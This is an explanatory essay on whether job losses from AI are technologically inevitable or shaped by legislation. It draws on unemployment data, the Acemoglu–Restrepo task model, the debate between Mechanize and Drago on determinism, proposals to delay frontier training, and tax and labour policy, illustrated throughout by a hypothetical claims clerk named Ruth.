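# Is job loss from AI inevitable, or does it depend on what legislatures decide?

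## What the dispute is about

Companies now use artificial intelligence (AI) programs for some of the work that only people used to do, such as writing software, answering customers and reading contracts. Economists, company executives and legislators mostly expect this to go further. They disagree about whether the number of people who lose work and income depends on the technology itself or on the laws on tax, labour, public spending and money under which firms adopt it. People asked much the same question about looms and industrial robots, but one forecast from the spring of 2025 strongly influenced the current debate.

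In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He also floated a tax of perhaps 3 percent on the revenue AI companies earn each time someone uses a model. Both sides of the dispute were present from the start in this interview, in which Amodei said that nobody could stop the train but that people could steer it "10 degrees in a different direction".

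Eighteen months later, US unemployment stood at 4.0 percent, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). The forecast runs to May 2030, so this figure cannot refute it. The figure also makes the labour market look slightly better than it is. The labour force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one, and the unemployment rate is the share of the labour force without a job. With 4 unemployed in a labour force of 100, the rate is 4 percent. If one of the four gives up looking, it becomes 3 in 99, or about 3 percent, though nobody has found work. Something like this happened in November 2026, when employers cut 6,000 jobs but the rate fell by a tenth of a percentage point because the labour force shrank by about 178,000. Over the year it shrank by a million, probably in part because of low immigration. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua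 that with net immigration near zero, even 47,000 new jobs a month would keep unemployment from rising (*U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026).

The US labour force is roughly 170 million, so counting all of the missing million as unemployed would raise the unemployment rate to about 4.6 percent, which is still less than half the low end of Amodei's range.

Amodei's own view has since shifted, as Lichtenberg (2026) traced in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why…*. In January 2026 Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". By May he was emphasizing workers whose remaining 10 percent of tasks would expand to fill the job. In June he returned to emphasizing lasting job loss. Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, found no material rise in US unemployment from AI, and no worsening among workers whose tasks people often use Claude to automate compared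 with other workers. He did see weaker hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI.

Outside the company, opinion is split. In a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 economists, cited in beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), eight expected no net change in the number of jobs, five expected losses and three expected growth. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who has long doubted the larger claims for AI, told *AI & Tech Brief* (Guggenheim, 2026) that AI could "definitely" do 10 percent of tasks and jobs within ten years, and that even this would be hugely disruptive.

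### Displacement and unemployment

Some of this disagreement is about words. Displacement happens when a machine or program takes over tasks that an employer used to pay people to do, whether or not those people end up unemployed. People often use the word more loosely, and in headlines it often means lost jobs. In Fox Business' *Lawmakers debate AI's impact on white-collar jobs as disruption fears grow*, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-chaired the House task force on AI, called job displacement a certainty and the idea that people will have fewer jobs "absolutely not true". These claims are consistent if the workers whom AI displaces find other work. Unemployment can also rise without any displacement, for example when restaurants lose customers in a recession.

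Economists call a lasting rise in unemployment from labour-saving machines technological unemployment. It is hard to identify in the statistics because people also lack work for other reasons. Slack means that workers and equipment stand idle because total spending is too low. For example, a hotel lays off cleaners when travel falls and rehires them when it recovers. Structural unemployment persists because workers do not match vacancies in skill or location, and more spending alone does not cure it. Full employment is the lowest unemployment rate an economy can sustain without accelerating inflation. Economists have to estimate this rate, which is never zero because some people are always between jobs. US unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, a level that Lichtenberg says the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, associates with full employment.

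These terms matter for policy. If a government mistakes structural unemployment for slack, its spending will cause inflation. If it mistakes slack for structural unemployment, it will retrain people for jobs that do not exist.

### Five links between a program and a pay packet

AI affects what people earn in five steps: a capability exists; firms adopt it; it displaces particular workers; total employment rises or falls; and particular people gain or lose. The example of Ruth, an invented claims clerk at a mid-sized insurer in Ohio, can show how one step can happen without the next. She spends thirty hours a week checking claim forms against policies and ten on the phone with customers whose claims have gone wrong.

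A software company releases a program that checks forms as accurately as Ruth does, but her job has not changed. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) also distinguishes between what AI can do and how it should be used, drawing on a real workplace. Jason Furman, who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, thinks that about ten people with AI could now do most of what its staff of thirty-five did then. He thinks that whether a president should run the council that way is a different and more important question.

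The insurer's managers decide whether to adopt the program. They compare the clerks' wages with the price of the program and the cost of fitting it to twenty years of untidy records. The law affects this comparison because the tax code treats payroll and software purchases differently, and because someone has to answer for a claim the program wrongly denies. If the program would cost more overall, Ruth keeps her job checking forms, however good the program is.

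Suppose the managers buy the program. It takes over thirty hours of Ruth's work, which is displacement, but she still has a job. The managers then face the choice that Amodei described to Fortune (2026). They can do the same with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the same resources, which "requires creativity". They could move Ruth to disputed claims full time, but they dismiss her and half her department.

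The country may or may not have fewer jobs as a result. Cheaper claims handling may lower premiums, and policyholders may spend the difference on things other people make. Or the savings may go to shareholders who spend little of them, while Ruth and her colleagues cut back at local shops. Public spending and interest rates also affect total employment, and the insurer's managers control neither.

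After five months Ruth finds work as a receptionist at three-quarters of her old pay. Unemployment insurance covered part of her lost wages while she searched, but nothing makes up for the lower pay in her new job unless legislators have set up wage insurance, which covers part of the gap for a limited time. Policyholders, shareholders and the software company are better off, and how much of their gain reaches Ruth depends on taxes and benefits. How much reaches people like her also affects total employment. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, pointed out in Axios' *Washington's next big debate* that AI companies need customers, and people without jobs can't buy much.

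Readers can easily mistake evidence about one link for evidence about another. In August 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported "no widespread displacement", using "displacement" in its looser sense, together with a 19 percent employment gap for young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI. The first finding is reassuring about total employment, but the second matters more to a recent graduate. Policies also target different links. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts them into "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts", which range from laws that slow adoption to support for people who have already lost their jobs.

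### Two senses of "inevitable"

Job loss from AI is inevitable in the strict sense if it will happen whatever anyone does, and in the practical sense if it will happen given what people are likely to do. Writers on AI switch between the two senses, often within a paragraph.

Frazier (2024), in *AI Will Displace American Workers*, separated the strict and practical senses of "inevitable". Legislators could in theory have banned the spinning jenny, an eighteenth-century machine that let one worker spin many threads at once. In practice, Frazier argued, whatever raises productivity has withstood attempts to restrict it. This claim about how legislators behave concerns only adoption, and Frazier went on to urge Congress to build better support for the workers who lose out. Axios also used the practical sense when it noted that China would keep racing ahead even if the United States throttled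 AI, since this is a prediction about the Chinese government. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), came closer to the strict sense in writing that lasting job loss "may be an intrinsic property of the technology", though only as a "decent possibility" and only "despite all our efforts".

The two claims need different evidence. A single country that had the same technology and kept its people in work would refute the strict claim but not the practical one, whose defenders could reply that other countries will not copy it. Settling that takes evidence about voters, lobbies and rival governments. Belief in the practical claim can also help make it true, since legislators who think nothing will work have little reason to try anything.

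Whether job loss is inevitable also depends on who is trying to prevent it. Ruth cannot stop her insurer from buying the program, and the insurer may have little choice if its competitors have bought it. Anthropic (2026), in a policy framework for AI's effects on work, writes that a firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market to those that do not". A legislature that sets one rule for every insurer avoids this problem, although it may face a similar one in competition with other countries.

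### When doing nothing is a choice

Ruth's employer bought the program under tax rules that Congress had written, and Ohio had set the level of the benefits she lived on after her dismissal, though nobody in Congress voted on the dismissal itself. Those laws were in force before the program existed and continued to have effects afterwards. Leaving them unchanged was one of the options legislators had, and like the others it had consequences.

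Government inaction is sometimes deliberate. At the Axios summit in September 2025, Jacob Helberg, a White House economic adviser, argued against assuming that government must "hold the hands of every single person getting displaced". Guggenheim reported that in July 2026 many senior House Democrats privately preferred to hold back the text of a bill on the most advanced AI systems until the next Congress, which they expected to control. An economist told Platformer that the United States already has plenty of people out of work whom "we've simply chosen not to help".

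Unemployment insurance is a more technical example. Since 1970 a federal programme has lengthened benefits in states where unemployment is high. Anthropic noted that the triggers for these extensions can fire late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass additional emergency extensions. Members of Congress who leave the triggers unchanged know to expect roughly the same problems in the next slump.

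Congress's failure to pass a law is not always a choice, since no member has thought of most of the laws it has not passed. Amodei argued that before AI's larger effects appeared, even willing legislators would have struggled to know what to write. That is a fair excuse for 2022, but it has become weaker each year since. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation caused by artificial intelligence*, published in November 2026, rejects uncertainty as a reason for failing to help workers now.

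Congress has 535 members, and a bill with majority support can still fail. Most legislation needs 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, and the president can veto a bill that passes. When a bill fails this way, the rules determine the outcome, which may be one that nobody wanted.

A more serious problem is that if every unpassed law counts as a decision, the claim that policy decides job loss is true by definition and therefore uninformative, because someone can always imagine a law that would have prevented the loss. A reasonable test is whether critics can name the measure, show that legislators knew of it and could have passed it, and say what it would have changed. The benefit triggers pass this test, but a tax on AI usage in 2015 fails it because nobody had proposed one.

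### Who makes the rules

Congress writes federal tax law, decides most federal spending, and sets the national minimum wage and the legal framework for unions. Since 1977 it has also required the Federal Reserve to pursue maximum employment and stable prices. The Fed does this partly by setting interest rates, which can do only so much for employment. It sets them without Congress's approval, but Congress could rewrite its mandate.

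States have more power over job loss from AI than the national debate suggests. They run unemployment insurance within a federal framework, can set minimum wages above the federal one, and license occupations. About 24 percent of US workers hold a license or certification, according to Anthropic. States are also the main regulators of insurance, so a rule requiring a human to review every denied claim would most likely come from a state rather than the federal government. Congress can override many state laws, and the AI industry has long wanted it to override those on AI, but by July 2026 Senate talks on a narrow override had faltered.

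Courts decide what these laws mean and whether a state law conflicts with a federal one. Judges also developed much of the doctrine of at-will employment, which lets employers in nearly every state dismiss a worker like Ruth without giving a reason.

### Three positions

Technological determinists hold that once machines can do a job more cheaply than people, competition will spread the machines and eliminate the jobs, whatever legislatures try. Others hold that the same machines can lead to high or low employment, depending on the laws around them. Sperling's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* adopts this view from two economists, quoting their words "Technology is not destiny." A third group, to which Anthropic's framework roughly belongs, holds that technology determines some of the five links and policy determines others.

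## Whether the path of AI can be altered at all

If technology follows its own course, a legislature has little say over the first of the five links, what machines can do. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, made an unusually blunt case that it does. The three founded Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate the whole economy. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley: people can put barriers in its way, but the water reaches the valley floor all the same. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

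1. Technologies come in a largely fixed order, because each depends on earlier ones and people find it soon after it becomes possible.
2. Societies cannot forgo a technology that gives its users a large and quick advantage, if nothing else does the job nearly as well.
3. In the long run, AI that replaces workers entirely will outcompete AI that assists them.
4. Companies will therefore build AI that automates virtually all jobs, whatever anyone decides now.

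In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, a co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, answered the essay section by section. The title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before people are born whether they will be saved.

Both sides have a commercial interest. The Mechanize essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers, and Workshop Labs is building AI models that each serve one person, which is one of the things Drago recommends building. These interests are a reason to check both sides' examples, but they don't determine whether the examples are true, such as whether the telephone had two inventors. Drago also argues that people who thought an outcome was certain would not need to recruit for it. This argument is weak because Barnett and colleagues claim only that if they did not build the technology, others would build it later, and people can want something to happen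 sooner even if they expect it to happen anyway.

### Inventions that arrive in pairs

The evidence that technologies arrive in a fixed order starts with simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the method of smelting aluminium that the industry still uses. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain reportedly ran their first jet engines a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. Barnett and colleagues add the recent case of GPT-4. They estimate that enough computing power to train it first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022 and released it in 2023.

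They also point to the Aztecs and the Spanish, who had developed separately for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519. Yet both had irrigated fields, cities on a grid, currency, tax officials and standing armies.

Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor is indispensable. If Bell had taken up another trade, people would have had telephones at about the same date. Simultaneous invention is weaker evidence that whole societies cannot alter the course of technology. Hall and Héroult independently invented the same process for smelting aluminum, but both drew on a body of chemistry that someone had paid for and taught.

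The Aztec comparison is meant to fill this gap, but Drago disputes it using the example of the wheel. People in Mesoamerica knew about wheels and put them on toys. The Maya built limestone causeways, one of them more than sixty miles long and almost straight, but nobody there used carts. Historians often explain this by a lack of animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. Similarly, Greeks of the second century BC built a geared machine for tracking the heavens, and nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

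These examples show that a society can leave a useful technology unused for centuries. Drago accepts that carts would have been more efficient and that going without them may have held these societies back. But the Aztecs could do without carts partly because they had no competitors who used them until the Spanish arrived in 1519, and few countries today are so isolated.

The Greek machine also shows that the timing can vary widely even if the order is fixed. Barnett and colleagues treat delay as a minor concession, writing that barriers "will only delay the inevitable". Delay may be minor on the scale of a civilization, but if Ruth, the claims clerk, is forty, a twenty-five-year delay would take her to retirement.

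### Technologies that people have refused

Nuclear power and human cloning look like exceptions to the claim that societies cannot refuse technologies that work. Barnett and colleagues argue that the United States nearly gave up on nuclear power because coal, oil, gas and dams could do the same job at about the same cost. Human cloning has been feasible for only about a generation, and any competitive benefit would take decades or centuries to appear. They therefore limit their claim to technologies with benefits that are large, quick and unavailable by other means.

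Their main example of such a technology is nuclear weapons, which many countries built and kept despite international efforts to stop them. They also cite other failed attempts to restrict technology. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press without stopping Protestantism. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption and gave up within five years.

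Nuclear weapons are weaker evidence for inevitability than they seem, because governments have limited how many countries have them. Nine countries do. Germany, Japan and South Korea have the industry to build them but have not, partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and partly because the United States promises to defend them. Barnett and colleagues could correctly answer that these countries rely on an ally's weapons and that no treaty has abolished the bomb. But if legislatures could similarly limit how widely firms use AI to replace people, they would change how many people lose work, even though the technology would still exist.

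Drago's more basic complaint is that the thesis cannot be falsified. Whenever people restrain a technology, defenders of the thesis can say that the technology must not have offered a decisive advantage. The complaint is partly fair. Barnett and colleagues give a criterion that someone could test by rating a set of technologies for speed, size of benefit and available substitutes before looking up what became of them, but they rated their own examples afterwards. They also give no date for full automation, so its failure to arrive by any particular year would not prove them wrong.

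Drago's case is strongest on energy. Barnett and colleagues say nuclear power was easy to refuse because substitutes existed. Drago points out that fossil fuels once had no good substitute either, and that people set out to make one. Governments subsidized solar and wind power while they were still too expensive, and manufacturers cut costs as they made more equipment, until the price could compete with coal. Drago puts renewables at close to half of all electricity production, which is too high. They make up roughly that share of the world's generating capacity but produce about a third of its electricity. The argument still holds with the lower figure. Whether a technology has a substitute depends partly on what governments have paid for, so in thirty years people may be able to refuse a technology that nobody can refuse today.

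### Assistants and replacements

By the same reasoning, societies could forgo AI that replaces workers if AI that assists them were nearly as productive. The Mechanize argument therefore depends on its third premise, that replacements will be much better.

Barnett and colleagues defend their view with the example of cleaning a room. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, so the number of people limits how many rooms get cleaned, however good the vacuum is. A robot that works without a person removes this limit, since a factory can make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They think the same logic applies to virtually every job.

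Drago, writing in 2025, replies that AI tools were then more useful than autonomous agents. He also expects makers of tools to learn faster, because they can sell to individuals, who outnumber companies and buy more quickly. Workers facing replacement would pay well for anything that kept them competitive. The researchers who can advance the field could also choose to work on tools, and they are so scarce that Meta reportedly raised an offer from $1 billion to $1.5 billion to hire one of them.

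The first of these points has become less convincing. By November 2026 Amodei was writing that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain", and an insurer that can buy a program to check forms unaided has little reason to buy one that helps Ruth check them. The market among threatened workers is also weak, as Drago acknowledges, because people can buy such tools only while they have wages. If enough of them lose their jobs first, assistive AI could be technically possible but too expensive to be worth making. Drago calls both visions of the future "extraordinarily speculative".

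The third premise is thus plausible for much office work, though the room-cleaning example supports it less than it appears to. Nobody minds whether a person or a machine vacuums an office, but some people do mind whether a person hears their complaint or decides their court case, and the law sometimes requires one.

Even if machines could do every job, people could still have an income. Matthew Barnett, one of the three, once put the chance that wages fall below what a person needs to survive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Drago quotes this estimate as an objection to Mechanize's whole enterprise. Drago also quotes Mechanize's answer, which is that rich countries already redistribute income on a large scale through progressive taxes and welfare programmes, and this suggests the wealth from automation will be widely shared. So even people who think the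 technology is beyond anyone's control rely on legislatures to make sure the people it replaces have enough to live on.

### How competition narrows the choice

The Mechanize essay attributes the path of AI to physical constraints and economic incentives, but it explains only briefly how incentives override a society's preferences. The political scientist Allan Dafoe had proposed a fuller explanation in 2015.

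Dafoe argued that technological determinism, a term critics mostly use as an insult, covers a family of claims that vary in two respects: how far technology develops independently of what people want, and how far it shapes the society that uses it. People can hold one without the other. Someone might think that AI will become more capable on much the same schedule whatever governments do, but that governments decide how many people lose income as a result. That person has a reason to work on unemployment insurance. Someone else might think that governments could have prevented today's AI, but that mass layoffs are certain once firms have it.

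Dafoe also argued that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending on the scale they study. A historian who follows one engineering team for a year will see quarrels, accidents and decisions that could have gone the other way, but one who compares fifty countries over two centuries will see nearly all of them adopt railways and electricity.

Competition connects the two scales. Suppose one of two countries with equal-sized economies adopts a technology that raises its growth from 2 to 4 percent a year. After 35 years its economy is about twice as large as its rival's, and it can afford a much larger army. The rival can copy the technology, accept a weaker position or, in the worst case, lose a war. In each case the technology spreads, even if most people in both countries dislike it. Dafoe called this military–economic adaptationism. Firms face the same pressure, but a firm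 that falls behind goes bankrupt.

Unlike the image of the stream, this account predicts that societies will have more freedom to choose where competition is weak. The Aztecs, who had no carts, fit this prediction. In *Technological change and the international system* (2021), Helen Milner and Sondre Solstad looked for the same pattern across two hundred years of data. They found that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among several states than when a few dominated, and that changes in the concentration of power came before changes in adoption. Government policies to promote technology were also related to worries about foreign competition. These findings support Dafoe's mechanism, but they also show that competitive pressure varies and works partly through government decisions. If governments can reduce their rivalry, for example by agreement, they can choose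 more freely.

With AI, the rivalry is mainly between the United States and China. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Amodei still wants a slower pace and says in the same essay that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it.

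### What a six-week delay changes

Anthropic's decision to delay its next model is a small test of what one competitor can do alone. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the company's announcement on November 30, 2026. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, which means getting a model to act as its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quoted a passage in which Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called the delay "very substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

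Anthropic put off one training run without stopping its research, and the decision bound no other company. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, estimated the effect of this delay using its model of how AI speeds up AI research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) reports that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later. The model implies about one day of delay for every two or three weeks of waiting, though Lifland thinks it slightly underestimates the effect.

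This is what Dafoe's mechanism would predict for a single firm, but it is poor evidence about what a law could do, since a law can cover every company in the country and can restrict research as well as training. Amodei has proposed such a law, which would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the wait applies again to each new model.

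In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) got a similar result for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. They estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and that the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted voluntarily would delay it by 37 days. They say the delay is limited because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Their result only weakly confirms Lifland's, since they used the AI Futures Project's own model. Nobody has observed any of these delays, and Lifland describes the estimates as highly uncertain.

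A rule that slowed the supply of computing power might do more than one that postponed a single training run. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of task that AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In this model, if the computing power that developers use grows half as fast, task length also grows half as fast. The evidence is modest. Within two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, those trained with more computing power handled longer tasks, in roughly the proportion the theory predicts. If the relationship holds, a lasting limit on computing power would slow progress for as long as it stayed in place.

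Five months would give Ruth's former colleagues one more season of pay. Some proposals aim for a much longer delay. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project wants governments to delay superintelligence until 2040, though its researchers don't think anyone can prevent it altogether. Lifland argues that a slowdown of many years probably requires an agreement with China, because the US lead is far too short to allow one otherwise. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted such an agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts the scale of AI training and some kinds of research, with verification because the parties do not trust each other. The draft shows what an agreement might contain, but neither government has signed it.

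Such an agreement would also protect fewer jobs than its scope suggests. It is meant to prevent catastrophe and would deliberately preserve access to current, safe AI applications, so Ruth's insurer could still buy a program that already exists. Slowing the development of more advanced AI would protect people whose work AI cannot yet do and give legislators more time to prepare for the rest.

### Steering AI towards tools that assist workers

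Legislators could also leave the pace of AI alone and try to influence the kind of AI that companies build. The MIT economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson have argued since 2023 for "pro-worker AI", meaning AI that makes workers' skills more valuable or gives them new tasks. At Ruth's insurer, such a program might find the relevant policy clause and similar past cases, so that a clerk could settle disputes that now go to a lawyer. They think companies put too much effort into replacing people, partly because the tax code favours equipment over wages. They proposed taxing equipment and wages more equally, spending public research money on tools that complement workers, and setting up a centre of AI expertise inside government. The centre would advise, among other things, on which tools are good enough for public education and health programmes.

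*Policies for the future of work should be based on its past* (Furman, 2024) calls the hope of developing AI that complements workers without replacing them "entirely unrealistic", for three reasons. Economists struggle to predict whether an invention will complement workers or replace them, and sometimes cannot agree even afterwards. Too many people and businesses innovate for a government to persuade them all to give up the profits from replacing labour. And a government that tries to redirect innovation is more likely to end up with less technology than with better technology. Furman concludes that labour market policy "should mostly take technology as given" and help people do well as work changes.

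Furman's view has little in common with the Mechanize view beyond the assumption that technology is hard to steer. Furman thinks doing nothing would be a mistake. Governments built universal high schools when Americans moved from farms to factories, and greatly expanded college when Americans moved from factories to services. The United States now spends about 0.1 percent of GDP on programmes that train people and match them to jobs, roughly a twentieth of what Denmark spends. Furman would increase this spending and use taxes and transfers to address the problems that jobs policy cannot fix.

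The record in energy suggests that governments can redirect invention. Solar power is one example, and the car industry is another. A 2016 study of car-industry patents across 80 countries, by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, found that firms facing higher fuel prices, taxes included, patented more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less combustion-engine technology. Fuel taxes reached all of these firms through the price of fuel, so governments did not have to persuade each one. Furman's point about the number of innovators is therefore a good objection to persuasion but not to taxes. The study also found that firms tended to keep inventing in the fields they had worked in before, which supports Drago's view that steering is easier early than late.

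The most serious limit to the comparison with energy is the difficulty of prediction, which Furman raises. A government can measure a power station's carbon emissions, but it has no such measure of whether software assists people or replaces them, because that often depends on the buyer. The dispute-handling program would let Ruth's insurer settle more cases with the same clerks, or the same number of cases with half of them. If Congress subsidized the program as pro-worker AI, the government might end up paying for layoffs. Electricity customers also get the same product from a wind farm as from a coal plant, so they lose nothing by switching once the price is right, whereas an employer that chooses software to assist its workers instead of replacing them has to keep paying their wages. And solar power needed decades of support before it could compete, while AI developers release new models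 every few months.

These problems are worst for policies that require officials to label each product. If Congress makes employing people cheaper relative to buying software, firms have a reason to look for tools that make good use of staff, and nobody has to label the tools. The government can also buy such tools itself. A public hospital or school district knows what it wants a tool for and controls its own staffing, so it can buy software that helps nurses or teachers without cutting their jobs. Public agencies buy enough health care and education to make that a large market, though private insurers would remain free to buy something else.

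## How automation raises or lowers the demand for workers

When firms adopt a program that does part of their employees' work, total demand for labour may fall or rise. Most economists who study the question start from the task model of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which describes production as a set of tasks that firms give to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) used the model to explain why US employment growth had slowed.

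### The choice for a single task

Suppose Ruth, the claims clerk, costs her insurer $30 an hour and checks six forms an hour, so each form costs $5 to check. The insurer will buy a program that can check a form for $4, including the cost of fixing its mistakes, but will leave the work with Ruth if the program costs $6 a form. The insurer will buy even a program that is no better than Ruth and only slightly cheaper.

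Once the program checks the forms, people do a smaller share of the tasks in settling a claim, and wages make up a smaller share of the insurer's costs. Economists call this the displacement effect. But automation also has a productivity effect. The insurer settles claims more cheaply, and when policyholders or shareholders spend the savings, other firms need more people for the tasks that machines don't do.

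Sometimes the new jobs appear in the industry that automated. Holzer's *The AI-Jobs Paradox* gives the example of Henry Ford's assembly line, which put skilled craftsmen out of work but made cars so much cheaper that the industry employed hundreds of thousands of people by 1929. Whether this happens depends on how much more customers buy. When each car takes half as much labour, carmakers need more workers only if sales more than double. Insurance claims are a less hopeful case, because the number of accidents doesn't rise when claims handling gets cheaper. Claims handlers who lose their jobs would mostly have to find work in other industries.

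### A worked example

In the simplest version of the model, every task receives the same share of total spending and everyone who wants a job has one. If machines do a share I of all tasks, people do the remaining 1 − I and receive that share of income:

w = (1 − I) × output per worker

Here w is the average wage and 1 − I is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. If output per worker is 100 and machines do 40 percent of tasks (I = 0.4), the wage is 0.6 × 100 = 60. If machines take over another tenth of all tasks (I = 0.5), the wage falls to 50 unless output per worker rises. Output per worker has to reach 120 to keep the wage at 60.

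An increase in automation of the same size gets harder to offset as automation proceeds. When I rises from 0.8 to 0.9, people's share of income halves, so output has to double to keep the wage the same. Some of the loss would probably come as unemployment rather than lower wages, since employers seldom cut pay quickly and minimum-wage laws rule out some cuts entirely.

How much output rises depends on how much the machines save. If AI takes over that extra tenth of tasks for $4 instead of $5, as with Ruth's forms, output would be about 102 and the wage 51, according to a rough calculation that ignores later changes in wages and machine prices. If the program costs 50 cents a form, output rises to about 126 and the wage to 63. At a price of around 80 cents, the wage stays the same as before the change.

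Automation that saves little can hurt workers more than automation that saves a lot, because both take the same tasks from workers but only a large saving creates much demand for them elsewhere. Economists call automation with small savings "so-so" automation. A common example is the automated phone menu, which costs a little less than a receptionist and adds little to anyone's income.

When firms create new tasks for people, output has to rise less to keep wages from falling. In an economy with ten tasks, of which machines now do five, firms might invent an eleventh that people do better, such as auditing the program's decisions. People would then do six of the eleven tasks, and output would have to reach only 110 to keep the wage at 60. With two new tasks, 103 would be enough. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that in the three decades before 2019, firms created fewer new tasks than in earlier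 decades, displacement sped up, especially in manufacturing, and productivity grew more slowly. All three changes lowered the demand for labour, though these data predate today's AI.

Early figures show that about as many firms use AI to create tasks as to replace them. In *AI and the American Workforce*, Palagashvili (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in July about research on US firms that use AI. About 44 percent used it to assist workers, 10 percent to replace tasks and 11 percent to create new ones, and over 95 percent reported no change in total employment. These figures count firms, not workers, so a bank that automates 500 people's tasks counts the same as a shop that gives one person a new task.

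They also leave out people who work outside firms. Palagashvili found that the number of self-employed people without employees rose 20 percent between 2022–2023 and 2025 in the ten occupations most exposed to AI, and hardly changed in the ten least exposed. AI may be making it easier to work alone, or firms may be hiring fewer people and leaving workers little choice, but the data don't show which.

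### What technology sets and what law can move

Technology determines two of the quantities in the model: which tasks machines can do, and how well they do them. Legislatures may be able to influence both over years, but they can't make today's programs more capable. Legislatures have more control over the relative cost of people and machines, the number of people looking for work, total spending, and the reward for inventing new tasks.

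A legislature can use taxes to change what the program costs relative to Ruth. If taxes made the program $1.50 a form more expensive relative to her, the insurer would keep her if the program costs $4 a form but replace her if it costs 50 cents. Taxes have the most influence over automation that saves little money, which is also the kind that lowers wages most. Preventing that kind of automation would reduce the country's output only a little.

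Competition law affects the price of AI too. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, model an economy in which AI replaces one group of workers, a second group builds AI, and a third group, such as doctors and teachers, does other work that AI doesn't replace. If a single company sells the AI, it charges more, so firms adopt less of it and the replaceable workers' wages fall less. The economy also produces less than it would with competing sellers, so there is less to share.

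Laws on immigration, retirement and working hours affect how many people look for work. When there are fewer workers, pay usually rises for those who remain. In Jackson and Kanik's model, this effect weakens once AI competes directly for the job, because the price of AI sets the wage of the workers it can replace. As AI improves, that wage falls, the wages of doctors and teachers rise in line with the economy, and those of AI builders rise faster. The ratio between the builders' wage and the replaceable workers' wage depends only on how productive AI is, not on how many people are in each group. If half of all claims clerks retired, the rest would still have to match the price of the AI that could do their work.

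Jackson and Kanik also show that taxes on the builders could leave every group better off than before AI, since the economy produces more. The tax rate needed to maintain replaceable workers' old standard of living first rises and later falls, because a growing economy can cover a fixed sum more easily. The rate has to keep rising if the goal is to maintain their share of the economy. The model assumes that taxing wages doesn't change how much people work, which makes redistribution look easier than it is.

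At any given level of automation, firms also hire more people when total spending is higher, and spending can fall if displaced workers buy less.

Legislators can use research grants to reward the invention of new tasks. Holzer recommends such grants for AI that complements people's skills. In *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026) propose a levy on the value that firms produce with AI and robots, with a lower rate for firms that create new kinds of jobs. No government has tried this. An insurer could qualify for the lower rate by renaming its remaining clerks "claims oversight specialists", so inspectors would have to judge whether the work had changed.

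### When machines can do every task

New tasks help workers only if people are better at them than machines. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that new jobs recombine mental functions people already had. For example, prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI, involves defining a goal, drafting a request, reading the result and deciding whether to try again. A machine that could already do each of these could do prompt engineering from the day the job was created. Korinek and Suh therefore ask what happens to wages as the world approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform all the tasks people can.

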